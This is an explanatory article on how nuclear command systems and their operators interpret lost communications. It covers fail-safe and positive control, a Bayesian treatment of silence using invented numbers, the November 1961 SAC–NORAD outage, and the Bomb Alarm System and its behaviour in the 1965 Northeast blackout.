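# Nuclear attack or broken line: how automated systems and people interpret lost communications

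## Why silence is ambiguous

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to watch for attack and send orders to its nuclear forces. Radars and satellites send warnings to a headquarters, and leaders send orders to bomber crews, missile silos and submarines. Both depend on links that can break. When one does, the people at the receiving end know only that messages have stopped, which could mean that an enemy has destroyed the sender or that a technician has unplugged a cable.

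An attacker would have good reason to strike communication links early. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US Secretary of Defense, expected a major attack to target radio antennas, telephone switching centres and the ground stations that control satellites. Satellites can fail once those stations stop sending them routine instructions. A single nuclear explosion several hundred kilometres up could cover the whole United States with an electromagnetic pulse, a surge of radio energy that can damage electronics. Explosions also add electrons to the lower ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper air. These electrons absorb high-frequency radio signals that would normally pass through and bend back to earth from higher up. From inside a bunker, then, a nuclear attack might well look like a general loss of communications.

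A nuclear attack might silence a communications line, but so might a power cut, a broken relay, a solar storm or a mistake. On 4 January 2026, air traffic controllers in Greece lost radio contact with most of the aircraft in their airspace and heard static instead. The outage lasted eight hours, and the authorities cleared the airspace. Theories of a cyberattack circulated within days, but an official inquiry found no evidence for them. According to The Press Project's *Inquiry attributes Athens FIR blackout to ‘digital noise’, rules out cyberattack*, many dissimilar systems that converge on one set of facilities had lost synchronization, which switched on a large number of transmitters and kept them transmitting. Reuters' *Greek airspace blackout linked to old systems, not cyberattack, report says* (2026) reports that investigators partly blamed outdated equipment but still considered the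 underlying cause unclear, even though they had more than a week to investigate and the network was not under attack.

A nuclear headquarters would have minutes to work out why communications had been lost. Carter estimated that a land-based intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast 10 minutes or less.

### Two errors and three responses

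Someone who has to act on silence can retaliate when there has been no attack, starting the nuclear war that the weapons exist to prevent, or fail to retaliate against a real one. The second error matters even before a war starts, because an enemy who can foresee it has less to fear from striking. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes a parallel requirement for the weapons themselves, which must always detonate on their targets when the president authorises it and never in any other circumstances.

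*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, 1995) calls the two errors false alerts and missed signals, and attributes both to imperfect information from sensors. With a given set of sensors and lines, a headquarters can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. For example, if it demands more proof before it acts, it will miss more real attacks. Reducing both errors requires better information.

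Designers have three basic responses to silence available to them.

- **Hold.** The forces do nothing until an order arrives.
- **Hand authority to someone else.** A successor, a deputy or a commander in the field gains the right to decide once contact with the leadership ends. Where leaders grant that right in advance, under stated conditions, the arrangement is called predelegation.
- **Act automatically.** A machine launches, or moves the forces closer to launching, with no further decision by anyone.

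Handing over authority passes the ambiguity to the successor, who faces the same dead lines, probably with a smaller staff and fewer instruments for finding out why they are dead. The handover also doesn't determine what the successor will do, which may be to wait. Most systems mix the three responses. In US practice, as Carter describes it, the authority to order nuclear use passes from the president and the secretary of defense to their successors, while the bomber crews further down the chain of command hold.

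### Fail-safe, fail-deadly and positive control

The engineering idea behind holding is older than nuclear weapons. Time's *FAIL SAFE* illustrates it with the "dead man's throttle" on American railways. The driver has to keep pressing a pedal or lever, and if he dies and lets go, the train makes an emergency stop. The designer assumes that whatever can fail will fail, and arranges for the failure to do little or no harm. In a fail-safe nuclear system, a fault or a missing signal does not lead to an attack.

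The train's brake is completely automatic, and it is safe because a stopped train is fairly harmless. A fail-deadly system can use the same mechanism, but its response to a loss of command leads towards retaliation. The distinction between fail-safe and fail-deadly therefore depends on the state the system ends up in when contact is lost, whether a person or a machine puts it there.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles from 1946 to 1992, built its alert procedure on the fail-safe principle. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (March 1958) explained the procedure to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. Crews could take off on a doubtful warning, fly to a given point on their route, and turn back there unless they had received a "go" word. The memorandum promised that this would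 get bombers into the air "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false".

Even a false alarm carried some risk, since aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs can crash. Missed messages were also a problem in a real war. In tests, SAC got the order to continue through to 95% of the aircraft. At that rate, about one bomber in twenty would have turned back during a real war because it missed the message. The Air Force expected to approach 100% in the near future.

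Missiles did not fit the scheme because nobody could recall them, as the Chief of Staff said. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that, as a result, leaders would need much less ambiguous evidence to fire a missile than to send a bomber, would take longer to decide, and would be less likely to fire at all.

The rule at the bombers' turning point is a case of positive control: forces may not attack without a further, authenticated order, so silence means stop. Writers use the phrase in different ways. Carter calls the duty not to shoot until told "negative control", and reserves "positive control" for the duty to respond reliably to genuine orders. Peter Hayes, in Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), also uses "positive control" for the assurance that the weapons will be usable whenever they are needed. "Fail-safe" has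 also taken on a broader meaning. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) uses "fail-safe review" for a periodic independent check on anything that might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use, including AI tools that influence how leaders interpret a warning. The narrow meaning, that forces do not attack without a message, is the one that matters when communications are lost.

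If silence means stop, as it does under that rule, an enemy who can impose silence can stop the retaliation. A decapitation attack kills or cuts off the people entitled to order retaliation. Wohlstetter counted six hurdles that a force had to clear to deliver a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived a nuclear attack. The third was making the decision and communicating it. Submarines and airborne bombers are good at surviving, but they had severe problems with this third hurdle because an enemy could jam their long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.

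He still supported positive control. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written in 1959, he argued that with weapons multiplying and dispersing, "positive signals are essential to avoid war by accident or miscalculation". In the next sentence of the copy held by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, he added that the control system must also be able to survive the attack it is meant to deter.

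A state whose communications might not survive an attack has a reason to stop requiring a positive signal before launch. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) explains that such a state may scatter its weapons in a crisis. This protects them only if people below the top leadership can also launch, since otherwise a strike on the leaders would disarm the whole force. But the more people who can launch, the greater the danger of an unauthorized launch. Press adds that merely delaying warnings and orders could give an attacker's other weapons time to reach the missiles, so even degraded communications may look like the start of a disarming strike. He suspects that the United States has only a few dozen critical NC3 sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, bombers and submarines, and he thinks poorer nuclear states are worse off.

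Fear of decapitation may be greater than the evidence supports. In the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Paul Davis recalls that several books of the 1980s exposed weak points in American command, but that the most credible assessment of the time held that a Soviet first strike would still bring massive, though perhaps less coherent, retaliation. Much depends on whether a country's weapons would survive a delay. Carter observed that missile submarines did not need rapid communications or reliable warning to do their job. A country with such forces has time to find out what caused an unexplained silence, while one whose missiles an attack would destroy within half an hour is under pressure to guess.

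### Weighing silence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that guess should move. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{silence})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{no attack})}$$

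The first fraction on the right comes from the prior probability, which is how likely an attack seemed before anyone noticed the silence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the silence is with an attack than without one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a headquarters has three lines to the outside world and each fails for ordinary reasons on 1 day in 1,000. An attack begins on 1 day in 100,000 and silences all three lines 90% of the time. If the ordinary failures are independent, all three lines fail on the same day once in a billion days. The likelihood ratio for total silence is therefore 0.9 divided by one billionth, or 900 million. Multiplying this by prior odds of roughly 1 to 100,000 gives odds of 9,000 to 1, so under these assumptions total silence would mean a 99.99% probability of an attack.

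Suppose instead that all three lines pass through one relay station, which fails on 1 day in 1,000. A single fault can now silence all three lines, so the likelihood ratio drops to 900. The odds of attack are then about 9 to 1,000, a probability of 0.9%, even though the headquarters staff observe the same silence as before.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent channels at once. Examples include the Greek outage and the fault that cut SAC off from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, in November 1961.

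In the final case, the headquarters still has a single relay but is in the middle of a crisis, and the chance of an attack on a given day has risen to 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is still 900, but the probability of attack is now about 47%.

| Arrangement | Chance of attack that day | Chance of total silence without attack | Probability of attack, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent lines, calm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.99% |
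| The same, plus a rare shared fault | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| One shared relay, calm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One shared relay, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| One shared relay, crisis, more faults | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 8% |

The probability that silence means an attack depends on the prior, which is the probability of an attack before contact was lost. Nobody has a good way of measuring the prior, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack and there is no past frequency to base it on. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck warn that probabilities resting on so little evidence may be "fuzzy", and they treat uncertainty about the probabilities as a problem in addition to uncertainty about the attack.

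The answer also depends heavily on whether the channels fail independently. The second row of the table adds a shared fault that occurs on 1 day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. No operator would have seen it, and no realistic amount of testing would reveal it. But it is a thousand times as likely as three separate breakdowns on the same day, and it raises the chance that the alarm is false from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 10. Adding a fourth or fifth line would not reduce this risk.

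Communications are also more likely to fail without a nuclear attack during a crisis. A crisis raises the prior probability of an attack, but it also overloads networks and gives people reasons to jam or sabotage them. Press points out that conventional bombing of ordinary military communications could damage nuclear links by accident. If the relay fails ten times as often in a crisis, as the last row of the table assumes, the probability of a nuclear attack falls from 47% to 8%. Lowering the chance that an attack would cause silence from 90% to 50% matters much less, since it would reduce the odds of an attack by less than half.

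A headquarters cannot tell from dead lines alone whether an attack or a fault silenced them. It also has to draw on wiring diagrams, fault logs and political judgement.

Actual procedure seems to have been cruder. In *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote an account by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command. By his account, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. In a crisis, the intelligence would already point towards attack, which Barrett, Baum and Hostetler compare to a Bayesian prior. NORAD had also become worried enough about sabotage to count an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis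 as a positive sign of attack.

If Blair is right, a tense week and a broken sensor could together have met the standard. A crisis and a silent sensor are both some evidence of an attack, since crises make attacks more likely and an attacker might well disable a sensor. But a two-out-of-three rule doesn't account for how often sensors break by themselves. In the invented example, the probability of an attack given a crisis and a silence was between 8% and 47%, which is too low to count as high confidence.

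### Signals that can settle the question

The way out is to look for something that an attack would produce and a broken relay would not, or the other way round. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after loss of command, reportedly combined dead communication links with evidence of nuclear explosions. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, lists light, radioactivity, seismic shock and air pressure as the things its sensors measured. The full range of confirming signals is somewhat wider:

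- **Flash:** a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a pulse of light with two peaks, and satellites can time its arrival to locate the burst.
- **Ground shock:** seismometers can register the explosion from a distance, though they also register earthquakes.
- **Pressure:** a blast wave raises the air pressure sharply as it passes.
- **Radiation:** a broken cable releases none, so a reading well above background is hard to explain away.
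- **Radar and satellite tracks:** infrared satellites can see the exhaust of rising missiles, and radars can later follow the warheads.
- **Other stations still on the air:** a site that answers from inside the supposed target area is evidence against an attack.
- **A human witness:** somebody near the silent site can look and report whether it is still there.

The humbler items on the list can be worth as much as the instruments. Take the crisis case with the single relay, where the probability of attack stood at 47%. Suppose that an officer telephones a town beside the silent base by a separate route and somebody picks up, and that this would happen 99 times in 100 if the relay had broken but only once in 100 under attack. The probability falls below 1%. (These figures are invented too.)

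Signals that could confirm an attack have to reach headquarters, and they may use the lines that have just failed. A detector that reports no flash is good evidence that there has been no attack, but if it stops reporting altogether, its silence is as ambiguous as the original loss of contact. Barrett imagines a Russian early-warning satellite that picks up flares near American missile fields, which could be launches, gas fires or sunlight on high cloud. Orbital debris then hits the satellite, and it stops transmitting. The operators now have an unconfirmed warning and a loss of contact, and each makes the other look more alarming, though they are unrelated.

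Checking one kind of sensor against another removes many false alarms. The United States and Russia both use satellites and radar together to detect launches, and Barrett notes that this screens out errors peculiar to either. It does not help against a fault in the equipment that handles data from both, or against a real event that resembles an attack on every instrument. An asteroid exploding in the atmosphere, for example, produces both a flash and a pressure wave, so requiring both signals gives very little protection against mistaking it for a nuclear explosion. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and roughly one a year reaches 20 kilotons. In October 1990 US satellites detected such an explosion over the central Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Department of Defense took several months to determine what it was.

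## The SAC and NORAD communications failure of November 1961

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, lost contact with the radars meant to detect Soviet missiles and with the air defence headquarters in Colorado that received their data. Contact returned a little over four minutes later, but by then SAC's commander had ordered bombers carrying hydrogen bombs to their runways.

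The earliest detailed account is *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a newspaper story published in the Washington Star the spring after the incident. SAC and the Pentagon had kept the incident secret for four months because officials feared the public would conclude, mistakenly in their view, that an error had taken the country to the brink of war. SAC also wanted to repair the fault before an enemy could exploit it. The officials who released the story therefore had an interest in presenting the night as a success. But they were describing a recent event, and some of the details hold up better than those in later retellings.

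### From the fault lights to the runways

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) then consisted of two radar stations, one at Thule in Greenland and one at Clear in Alaska. At 5 a.m., lights on a signal board in SAC's underground command post indicated that something was wrong with the system. The officers on duty realised that an enemy might have destroyed the stations, a logical first step in a massive attack. Missiles could land in the United States within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic.

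They told General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, and tried to check with Air Defense Command, which shared an operations centre with NORAD at Colorado Springs, but the lines were dead.

Either an attack was under way or the equipment had failed, and in Fryklund's account both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its peak, but American intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike. It had also judged that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to wound the United States and ensure its own destruction. Equipment failure seemed unlikely because SAC had duplicate and even multiple circuits, which in theory made it impossible to lose contact with BMEWS and Colorado Springs at once.

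Without waiting to find out whether it was an attack or a broken line, Power used a red telephone connected to every SAC base to order all the bombers on alert to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off. Crews ran to aircraft already loaded with bombs. In Omaha, officers prepared for war while also looking for a fault in their communications.

Then the lines came back. The radars were undamaged, and Colorado Springs had not been attacked. As a precaution, Power still let the bombers continue to the runways, and the full alert force was waiting to take off 12½ minutes after his first order. He then returned it to routine alert.

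That force was half of all SAC's bombers. President Kennedy had raised the share from a third, and SAC had reached the new level only in July, according to Strategic Air Command's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), an official history of its alert operations. The bombers had to be ready within 15 minutes. Some officers had doubted that half of them could meet that standard, so SAC was proud when they did.

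Fryklund dates the night only to "late last fall", but a recollection published fifty years later supports both the date and the hour. In *B-47 bomber crews loaded with hydrogen bombs* (Don Moore's War Tales, 2011), Donald Gatrell, a former B-47 crew chief at Little Rock, Arkansas, remembered horns sounding at about 5 a.m. on the day after Thanksgiving, which in 1961 was 24 November. He also remembered that his aircraft were still on the runway an hour later with their engines running.

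### Where the backup lines met

The Pentagon told Fryklund that a design mistake had apparently caused the failure. Several lines connected SAC with Colorado Springs so that some would still work if others failed, but they all ran together at one point, where the fault occurred.

The rest of the network was much less fragile. *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study by Ray, describes two separate routes from each radar station. Signals from Thule could travel by submarine cable to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. A transmitter could also bounce them off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island, and they then continued through Labrador. One route from Clear followed the Alaska Highway through Canada, and the other used a submarine cable down the Pacific coast. The second routes had a practical use, because fishing trawlers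 severed cables in this period.

All four routes ended at Colorado Springs, and NORAD's display centre there sent the data on to Omaha. Air Force headquarters rejected plans to give SAC its own feed from the radars, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*.

The fault lights and the dead lines were probably a single piece of evidence. The data that NORAD sent to SAC included the working status of the radar stations, so a break between Colorado Springs and Omaha would have stopped both that data and the telephone calls. The officers in Omaha saw signs of trouble in both the Arctic and Colorado, thousands of kilometres apart, which is what a coordinated attack might look like. But if the lights came on because the status data had stopped, the dead lines added almost nothing to the case for an attack.

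The silence was more frightening because the officers trusted the backup lines. As in the invented example of the three independent lines, an innocent explanation seemed to require several unrelated failures at once. The officers' beliefs did not change the relay station's chance of breaking down, but a correct wiring diagram would have given Power a good reason to suspect that it had.

Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, a list of Cold War alerts by a writer on technological accidents, notes that in May 1961 American radicals dynamited three microwave towers. The explosions interrupted SAC's alert network and briefly raised fears of Soviet sabotage, which most analysts expected to precede a first strike. Chiles suggests that the incident could have influenced SAC's reaction in November, perhaps by adding to the alarm. It could equally have reassured the officers, since it showed that SAC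 could lose important links without Soviet involvement.

By April 1962 the Pentagon was saying that the lines no longer ran together at any point, though it had believed much the same before the outage.

### Which details hold up

Most later versions resemble the one in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* by Alan Phillips, a physician who campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Where his sources disagreed, Phillips followed Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces, because Sagan referred to original sources throughout. Phillips's account agrees with Fryklund's on the main points: all the links failed, only two explanations seemed possible, and the crews had instructions not to take off without further orders. It adds a cause for the failure and a second way SAC could have learned that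 there had been no attack.

Phillips attributes the failure to a motor that overheated at a relay station in Colorado and interrupted all the lines. Chiles blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence*, a short summary from a German political foundation, blames an AT&T switch. These may be partial descriptions of one event, since a technician's mistake could make a motor overheat. The motor explanation is better supported, because it presumably comes from Sagan and his references, whereas Chiles gives his explanation in a working outline without naming a source. Fryklund can't settle the matter because the Pentagon refused to make the exact cause public. All four accounts are compatible with a failure at one place.

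Phillips also says that the outage cut SAC off from three BMEWS stations, including one at Fylingdales in England, and the German summary repeats the number. This is almost certainly wrong, and Fryklund's count of two is correct. According to Ray's history, construction at Fylingdales started in late 1960 and the station first became operational in September 1963. Clear had become operational on 30 September 1961, eight weeks before the outage.

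Accounts differ on how SAC found out that Thule was safe. According to Phillips, headquarters reached a B-52 bomber circling near Thule by radio, and the crew contacted the radar stations and reported that no attack had taken place. Fryklund mentions no such aircraft and writes that the lines simply came back. Chiles says that SAC used short-wave radio to rule out an attack, which could mean a call to either a bomber or a ground station.

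A B-52 could well have been near Thule. SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties by 1961, and by 1968 a bomber nearby was a regular part of the station's communications. Its absence from a newspaper story that the Pentagon had partly censored proves little. The bomber's report may have arrived shortly before or after the lines returned. The German summary's claim that only the bomber's contact with a radar station averted a response has much less support. Power had not ordered an attack, and by Fryklund's account the restored lines were enough to end the fear of war within minutes. A report from Thule would also not have explained the lost contact with Colorado Springs, though it would have made an attack there seem much less likely.

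The accounts also differ on whether NORAD stopped receiving warning data. Chiles says the failure kept data from Thule from reaching Colorado Springs, while Phillips describes only SAC as cut off. If Phillips is right, officers in Colorado could see that no missiles were coming but had no working line to tell SAC.

If true, two of Gatrell's recollections would make the night more dangerous than Fryklund's story suggests. Gatrell said that some other squadrons had already taken off for their targets, and that someone had seen what looked like incoming missiles on the radar before the link to Thule failed. Neither claim appears in the other accounts, and Fryklund states plainly that the bombers did not take off. As a crew chief on the flight line in Arkansas, Gatrell is a useful witness to the horns and the long wait, but he was in no position to observe the other squadrons or the radar.

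A reader who had been a technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base in New York told Phillips that the order first arrived there as an "Alpha" alert. He said this was the highest level, at which bombers would fly straight to their targets without waiting for another order. A correction to "Cocoa", which kept them on the runway with engines running, arrived before any had left. Chiles uses nearly the same name, "Coco", for a possible alert in October 1960, so the technician's vocabulary is probably genuine. The rest of his account is one person's unverified memory, and such an alert would have contradicted SAC's fail-safe procedure. If he was right, the most serious error of the night was made in relaying Power's order, which was itself cautious.

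### An order Power could reverse

The automatic part of the sequence ended with the fault lights. People decided what the lights might mean, whom to call and what to tell the bomber crews. They also knew things the board did not show, including that no Soviet preparations had been reported and that a Soviet attack was estimated to be suicidal. Neither ruled out an attack, since a government planning a surprise would try to hide its preparations and intelligence estimates can be wrong. But both lowered the prior probability of an attack, and a machine that combined a BMEWS fault with a dead line to Colorado would have taken neither into account. Wainstein and colleagues add that attacking BMEWS could itself alert the Americans, so an enemy who wanted surprise had some reason to leave it alone.

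Power could give his order without knowing whether an attack was coming or the lines had merely failed. Bombers at the end of a runway with engines running could leave much sooner than bombers on their parking stands, and the crews could taxi back if there was no attack. A false alarm would use some fuel, give the crews a frightening morning and risk accidents on the ground. While the aircraft moved, the staff could keep looking for an explanation.

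Power had a stronger option that was also reversible, because positive control let SAC launch bombers on an ambiguous warning. Fryklund notes that if Power had told the crews to scramble, almost all the alert aircraft could have been in the air and heading for their targets. Wainstein and colleagues note that, with enough warning, missile crews could begin a countdown and hold it to shorten the time to launch, but they could go no further without committing to a strike. SAC had about 200 operational intercontinental missiles by October 1962, so a growing part of its force lacked the choice Power had used a year earlier.

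Even with bombers, the reversible alert gave Power very little time. If missiles had been crossing the Arctic when the lights came on, the first could have landed about 15 minutes later, and the alert force needed 12½ minutes from Power's order just to get into position. The order worked well because the outage lasted four minutes. If the lines had stayed down for 15 minutes, Power would have had to launch the bombers or accept that he might lose them on the ground, and a radio report from a B-52 near Thule would then have been very valuable.

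### Checks on one side only

The Pentagon maintained that the country had never been close to accidental war. Power had used his professional judgement and had readied his forces to fight but had not sent them. If he had sent them, the fail-safe rule would still have applied. SAC and the country's civilian and military leaders would have had at least two hours to look for other signs of attack before the final "go" signal, and the president would have decided whether to proceed. The Pentagon held that any one of these checks would have stopped the attack.

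This claim is fairly convincing when applied to an American attack launched by mistake. The checks were less independent than they appear in the list, because radar evidence would still have had to reach Omaha through whatever communications were working. But the last check was fail-safe, so it would have held even if communications had stayed down.

The claim leaves out how the Soviet Union might have reacted. Phillips describes how one side might raise its readiness while it checks a false alarm, the other side might detect this and raise its own, and the first side might take that response as confirmation of the original warning. This sequence is more likely in tense periods such as the Berlin crisis. None of the accounts records a Soviet response in November 1961, and bombers taxiing briefly in the dark may have attracted little notice. Much would depend on where the bombers were. Phillips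 says SAC alerted its bases in the United States, but Fryklund says it alerted bases all over the world. SAC also kept bombers on alert in Britain, Spain and Morocco, where Soviet observers might have found them easier to watch.

Launching the bombers would have been far more conspicuous. Hundreds of aircraft would have flown towards the Soviet Union during the two hours that the Pentagon counted as a safety margin, and Soviet commanders would have had no way of knowing that the crews had orders to turn back.

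## The Bomb Alarm System, the 1965 blackout and the 1968 Thule crash

When SAC lost its lines in November 1961, its officers had no instrument that could show whether a bomb had exploded in Colorado or Greenland. Western Union, the telegraph company, was already building one for the Air Force. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, design work began in 1959. The Air Force wanted to find out quickly whether a nuclear attack had happened, partly so that leaders would not launch missiles by mistake.

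The Bomb Alarm System became operational on 1 September 1962, according to *NUDET, Bomb Alarm and B/C Reporting Systems*, a declassified chapter of a NORAD history. The system had sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States and at the BMEWS radar stations at Thule and Clear. NORAD also wanted sensors at Fylingdales in Britain, the third BMEWS station, but put off a firm decision while it looked for a way to cut the high cost of leased circuits. The museum lists Fylingdales as part of the network, so NORAD presumably found the money later.

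### How the alarm worked

Computers Are Bad's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022), an article in a technology newsletter, explains why a nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The explosion gives off an immense burst of light, but within about a millisecond its shock wave becomes so hot and electrically charged that it blocks most of the light. As the shock wave expands and weakens, the light escapes again in a slower second pulse. Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* reports that Clarence Deibert, the engineer in charge of the alarm system's design, wrote in 1963 that this pattern distinguishes a nuclear explosion from every natural source of heat radiation.

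The sensors were white aluminium cylinders, mostly on top of telephone poles, with a small lens that focused light from any direction onto three photocells. System Development Corporation's *Civil Defense Warning System Research Support* (1966), a study for the Office of Civil Defense, describes a two-step test. A very sudden first pulse of light changed the sensor's status from green to yellow. If the light was still strong one second later, and stayed strong for at least another second, the status changed to red. Computers Are Bad also describes a short pulse followed by a long one, but gives different timings, including a limit of 30 milliseconds, rather than 30 microseconds, for the rise of the first pulse.

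Each target had three sensors around it, about 11 miles from the centre and 19 miles from one another. A blast wave from the centre would take more than half a minute to reach them, while the alarm signal lasted two seconds. A bomb that missed the centre might destroy one sensor before it could send its signal, but the other two should still have had time to send theirs.

The wiring made it possible to distinguish an explosion from a dead line. In normal operation each sensor sent a steady tone of 1,100 hertz to a signal station up to 20 miles away. When it detected the double flash, it sent one second of 920 hertz and one second of 720 hertz instead. A broken sensor or a cut wire sent no tone at all. The signal station therefore had three possible inputs, and headquarters had a display for each:

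- **Green:** the normal tone, meaning that the sensor was working and had detected no explosion.
- **Yellow:** no tone, meaning that the sensor had failed or lost contact.
- **Red:** the two alarm tones, meaning a nuclear detonation.

A broken wire should have produced only yellow, because reporting an attack required two particular tones in the right order, which a dead wire cannot generate. A simpler alarm that reported an attack whenever its signal stopped would have mistaken a fallen telephone pole for a bomb.

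Western Union also made breaks easy to locate. The signal stations sat on long loops of telegraph line, and a master control centre polled each loop every couple of minutes. Any station that went 2.5 minutes without being polled sent a status message anyway. If the line broke, the centre still received messages from the stations beyond the break, so it could identify the failed section. The three sensors around each target reported through three different control centres, so the loss of one centre would not hide an attack. After a red signal the computer polled again, and any new yellows probably marked sensors that the blast had destroyed.

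Operators could test the whole chain remotely by setting off flash bulbs inside a sensor and waiting for the red message. The Air Force also tried the system on a real explosion, a small nuclear test in Nevada code-named Small Boy. Engineers put three sensors around the site and made them more sensitive than usual because the bomb was weak. The alarms promptly appeared at the Pentagon and at the bases that housed NORAD and SAC.

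The red lamp for a target on the headquarters map came on only if two of the target's three sensors were red, or if one was red and the other two were yellow. The second condition makes sense for an attack, since a bomb might knock out two sensors and leave only one able to report. System Development Corporation found that single sensors went red 13 times in 1963 without lighting a map lamp. The system had at least some working coverage of its targets more than 99.98% of the time.

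The Bomb Alarm System was weaker at detecting attacks than at avoiding false alarms. Fog and cloud could hide the flash. Many likely targets, including missile fields, had no sensors, and the network gave no estimate of a bomb's size. Around Washington, where several triangles overlapped, it would probably have counted one large bomb as four. System Development Corporation thought it was probably the best system available but of only limited use for warning. A fully green board meant that no bomb had exploded near a working sensor in reasonably clear air, but it could not rule out explosions across much of the country.

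### The 477L system

The Air Force was developing a more ambitious detector, known as 477L. The Secretary of Defense approved the plan in October 1960, and General Electric won the contract for a prototype in February 1962. The first phase covered the area around Washington from four sensor sites, one each in Pennsylvania, Virginia, Maryland and West Virginia. A second phase was meant to cover target areas across the United States and Canada and to supply data for fallout warnings, but the programme office had to restudy it.

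Each site had three kinds of sensor. Antennas picked up the electromagnetic pulse and located its source, optical sensors estimated the size of the explosion from the timing of the flash, and buried seismometers detected the ground shock. The computer issued a first report only after at least three sites detected a pulse within ten milliseconds of one another and a seismometer detected a tremor at a matching time.

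Requiring two unrelated effects did not rule out false alarms, because lightning also produces electromagnetic pulses and the ground shakes all the time. In the 1964 tests, pulses that matched at three sites turned up about four times a day, and the seismometers produced an average of 164 messages per site per day. Some pulses and seismic messages coincided by chance. Between July and mid-October, the season with the most lightning, the system gave 5.6 false alarms a month, which engineers hoped to get below one. In simulations, a heavy enough burst of lightning filled the computer's input buffers and stopped it from reporting any detonations.

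System Development Corporation judged 477L unsuitable for warning of an attack because it raised so many false alarms. The Bomb Alarm System used only photocells and had lit no map lamps in 1963. Its advantage was that little except a nuclear explosion produces a double flash, whereas many harmless things produce a radio pulse or a tremor. By Bayes' rule, one signal with a high likelihood ratio can be stronger evidence than two with low ones.

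### The blackout of 9 November 1965

At about 5:27 p.m. on 9 November 1965, power failed from Ontario to New York City. Baruch College's *The Northeast Blackout* attributes the failure to a faulty relay at the Adam Beck power station in Ontario. More than 30 million people in eight US states and two Canadian provinces lost electricity, some for up to 13 hours, according to the New England Historical Society's *The Great Northeastern Blackout of 1965*.

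The blackout was an unplanned test of the Bomb Alarm System. All the displays for the area should have turned yellow, but two, for different cities, turned red. Phillips blames circuit errors. Anyone looking at the displays would have known that a large part of the Northeast had gone dark and that the alarm was reporting nuclear explosions at two places. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency that prepared the government for war and disaster, went on full alert.

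The military apparently did not, though Phillips is cautious on this point and gives no reason. The reason may be that NORAD had its own radars to check and they showed no missiles. A civilian command centre would have had less evidence to weigh against a red light.

Phillips does not name the two cities. Computers Are Bad has a partial list of the network's targets, and three of them were in states that lost power: New York City, Suffolk County Air Force Base on Long Island and Westover Air Force Base in Massachusetts. That makes them candidates, but it isn't evidence that any of them showed red. The number of cities matters more than which ones they were, because a second red signal from another city looks like independent confirmation of the first.

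The rule for lighting the map lamp may have made false reports more likely. On an ordinary day, a false red from one sensor did not light the lamp, because its two neighbours were green. That rule had stopped all 13 false reds in 1963. In a power cut, both neighbours could go yellow, and one red with two yellows was enough to light the lamp. One bad circuit per city would then have produced the false report of an explosion, instead of the usual two. Phillips does not say whether this happened, but any widespread loss of power weakened the protection against false alarms, because dead sensors counted as a sign of blast damage.

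### What a red signal was worth

The invented headquarters with three lines and one shared relay shows how much this matters. In calm times, total silence there meant a 0.9% chance of an attack. Suppose that the staff can now look at a bomb alarm, which turns red in 90% of attacks and in 1% of ordinary faults. The likelihood ratio of a red signal is 90, and

$$0.009\times\frac{0.90}{0.01}=0.81$$

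Odds of 0.81 to 1 are a probability of about 45%. The red signal has turned a remote possibility into nearly an even chance.

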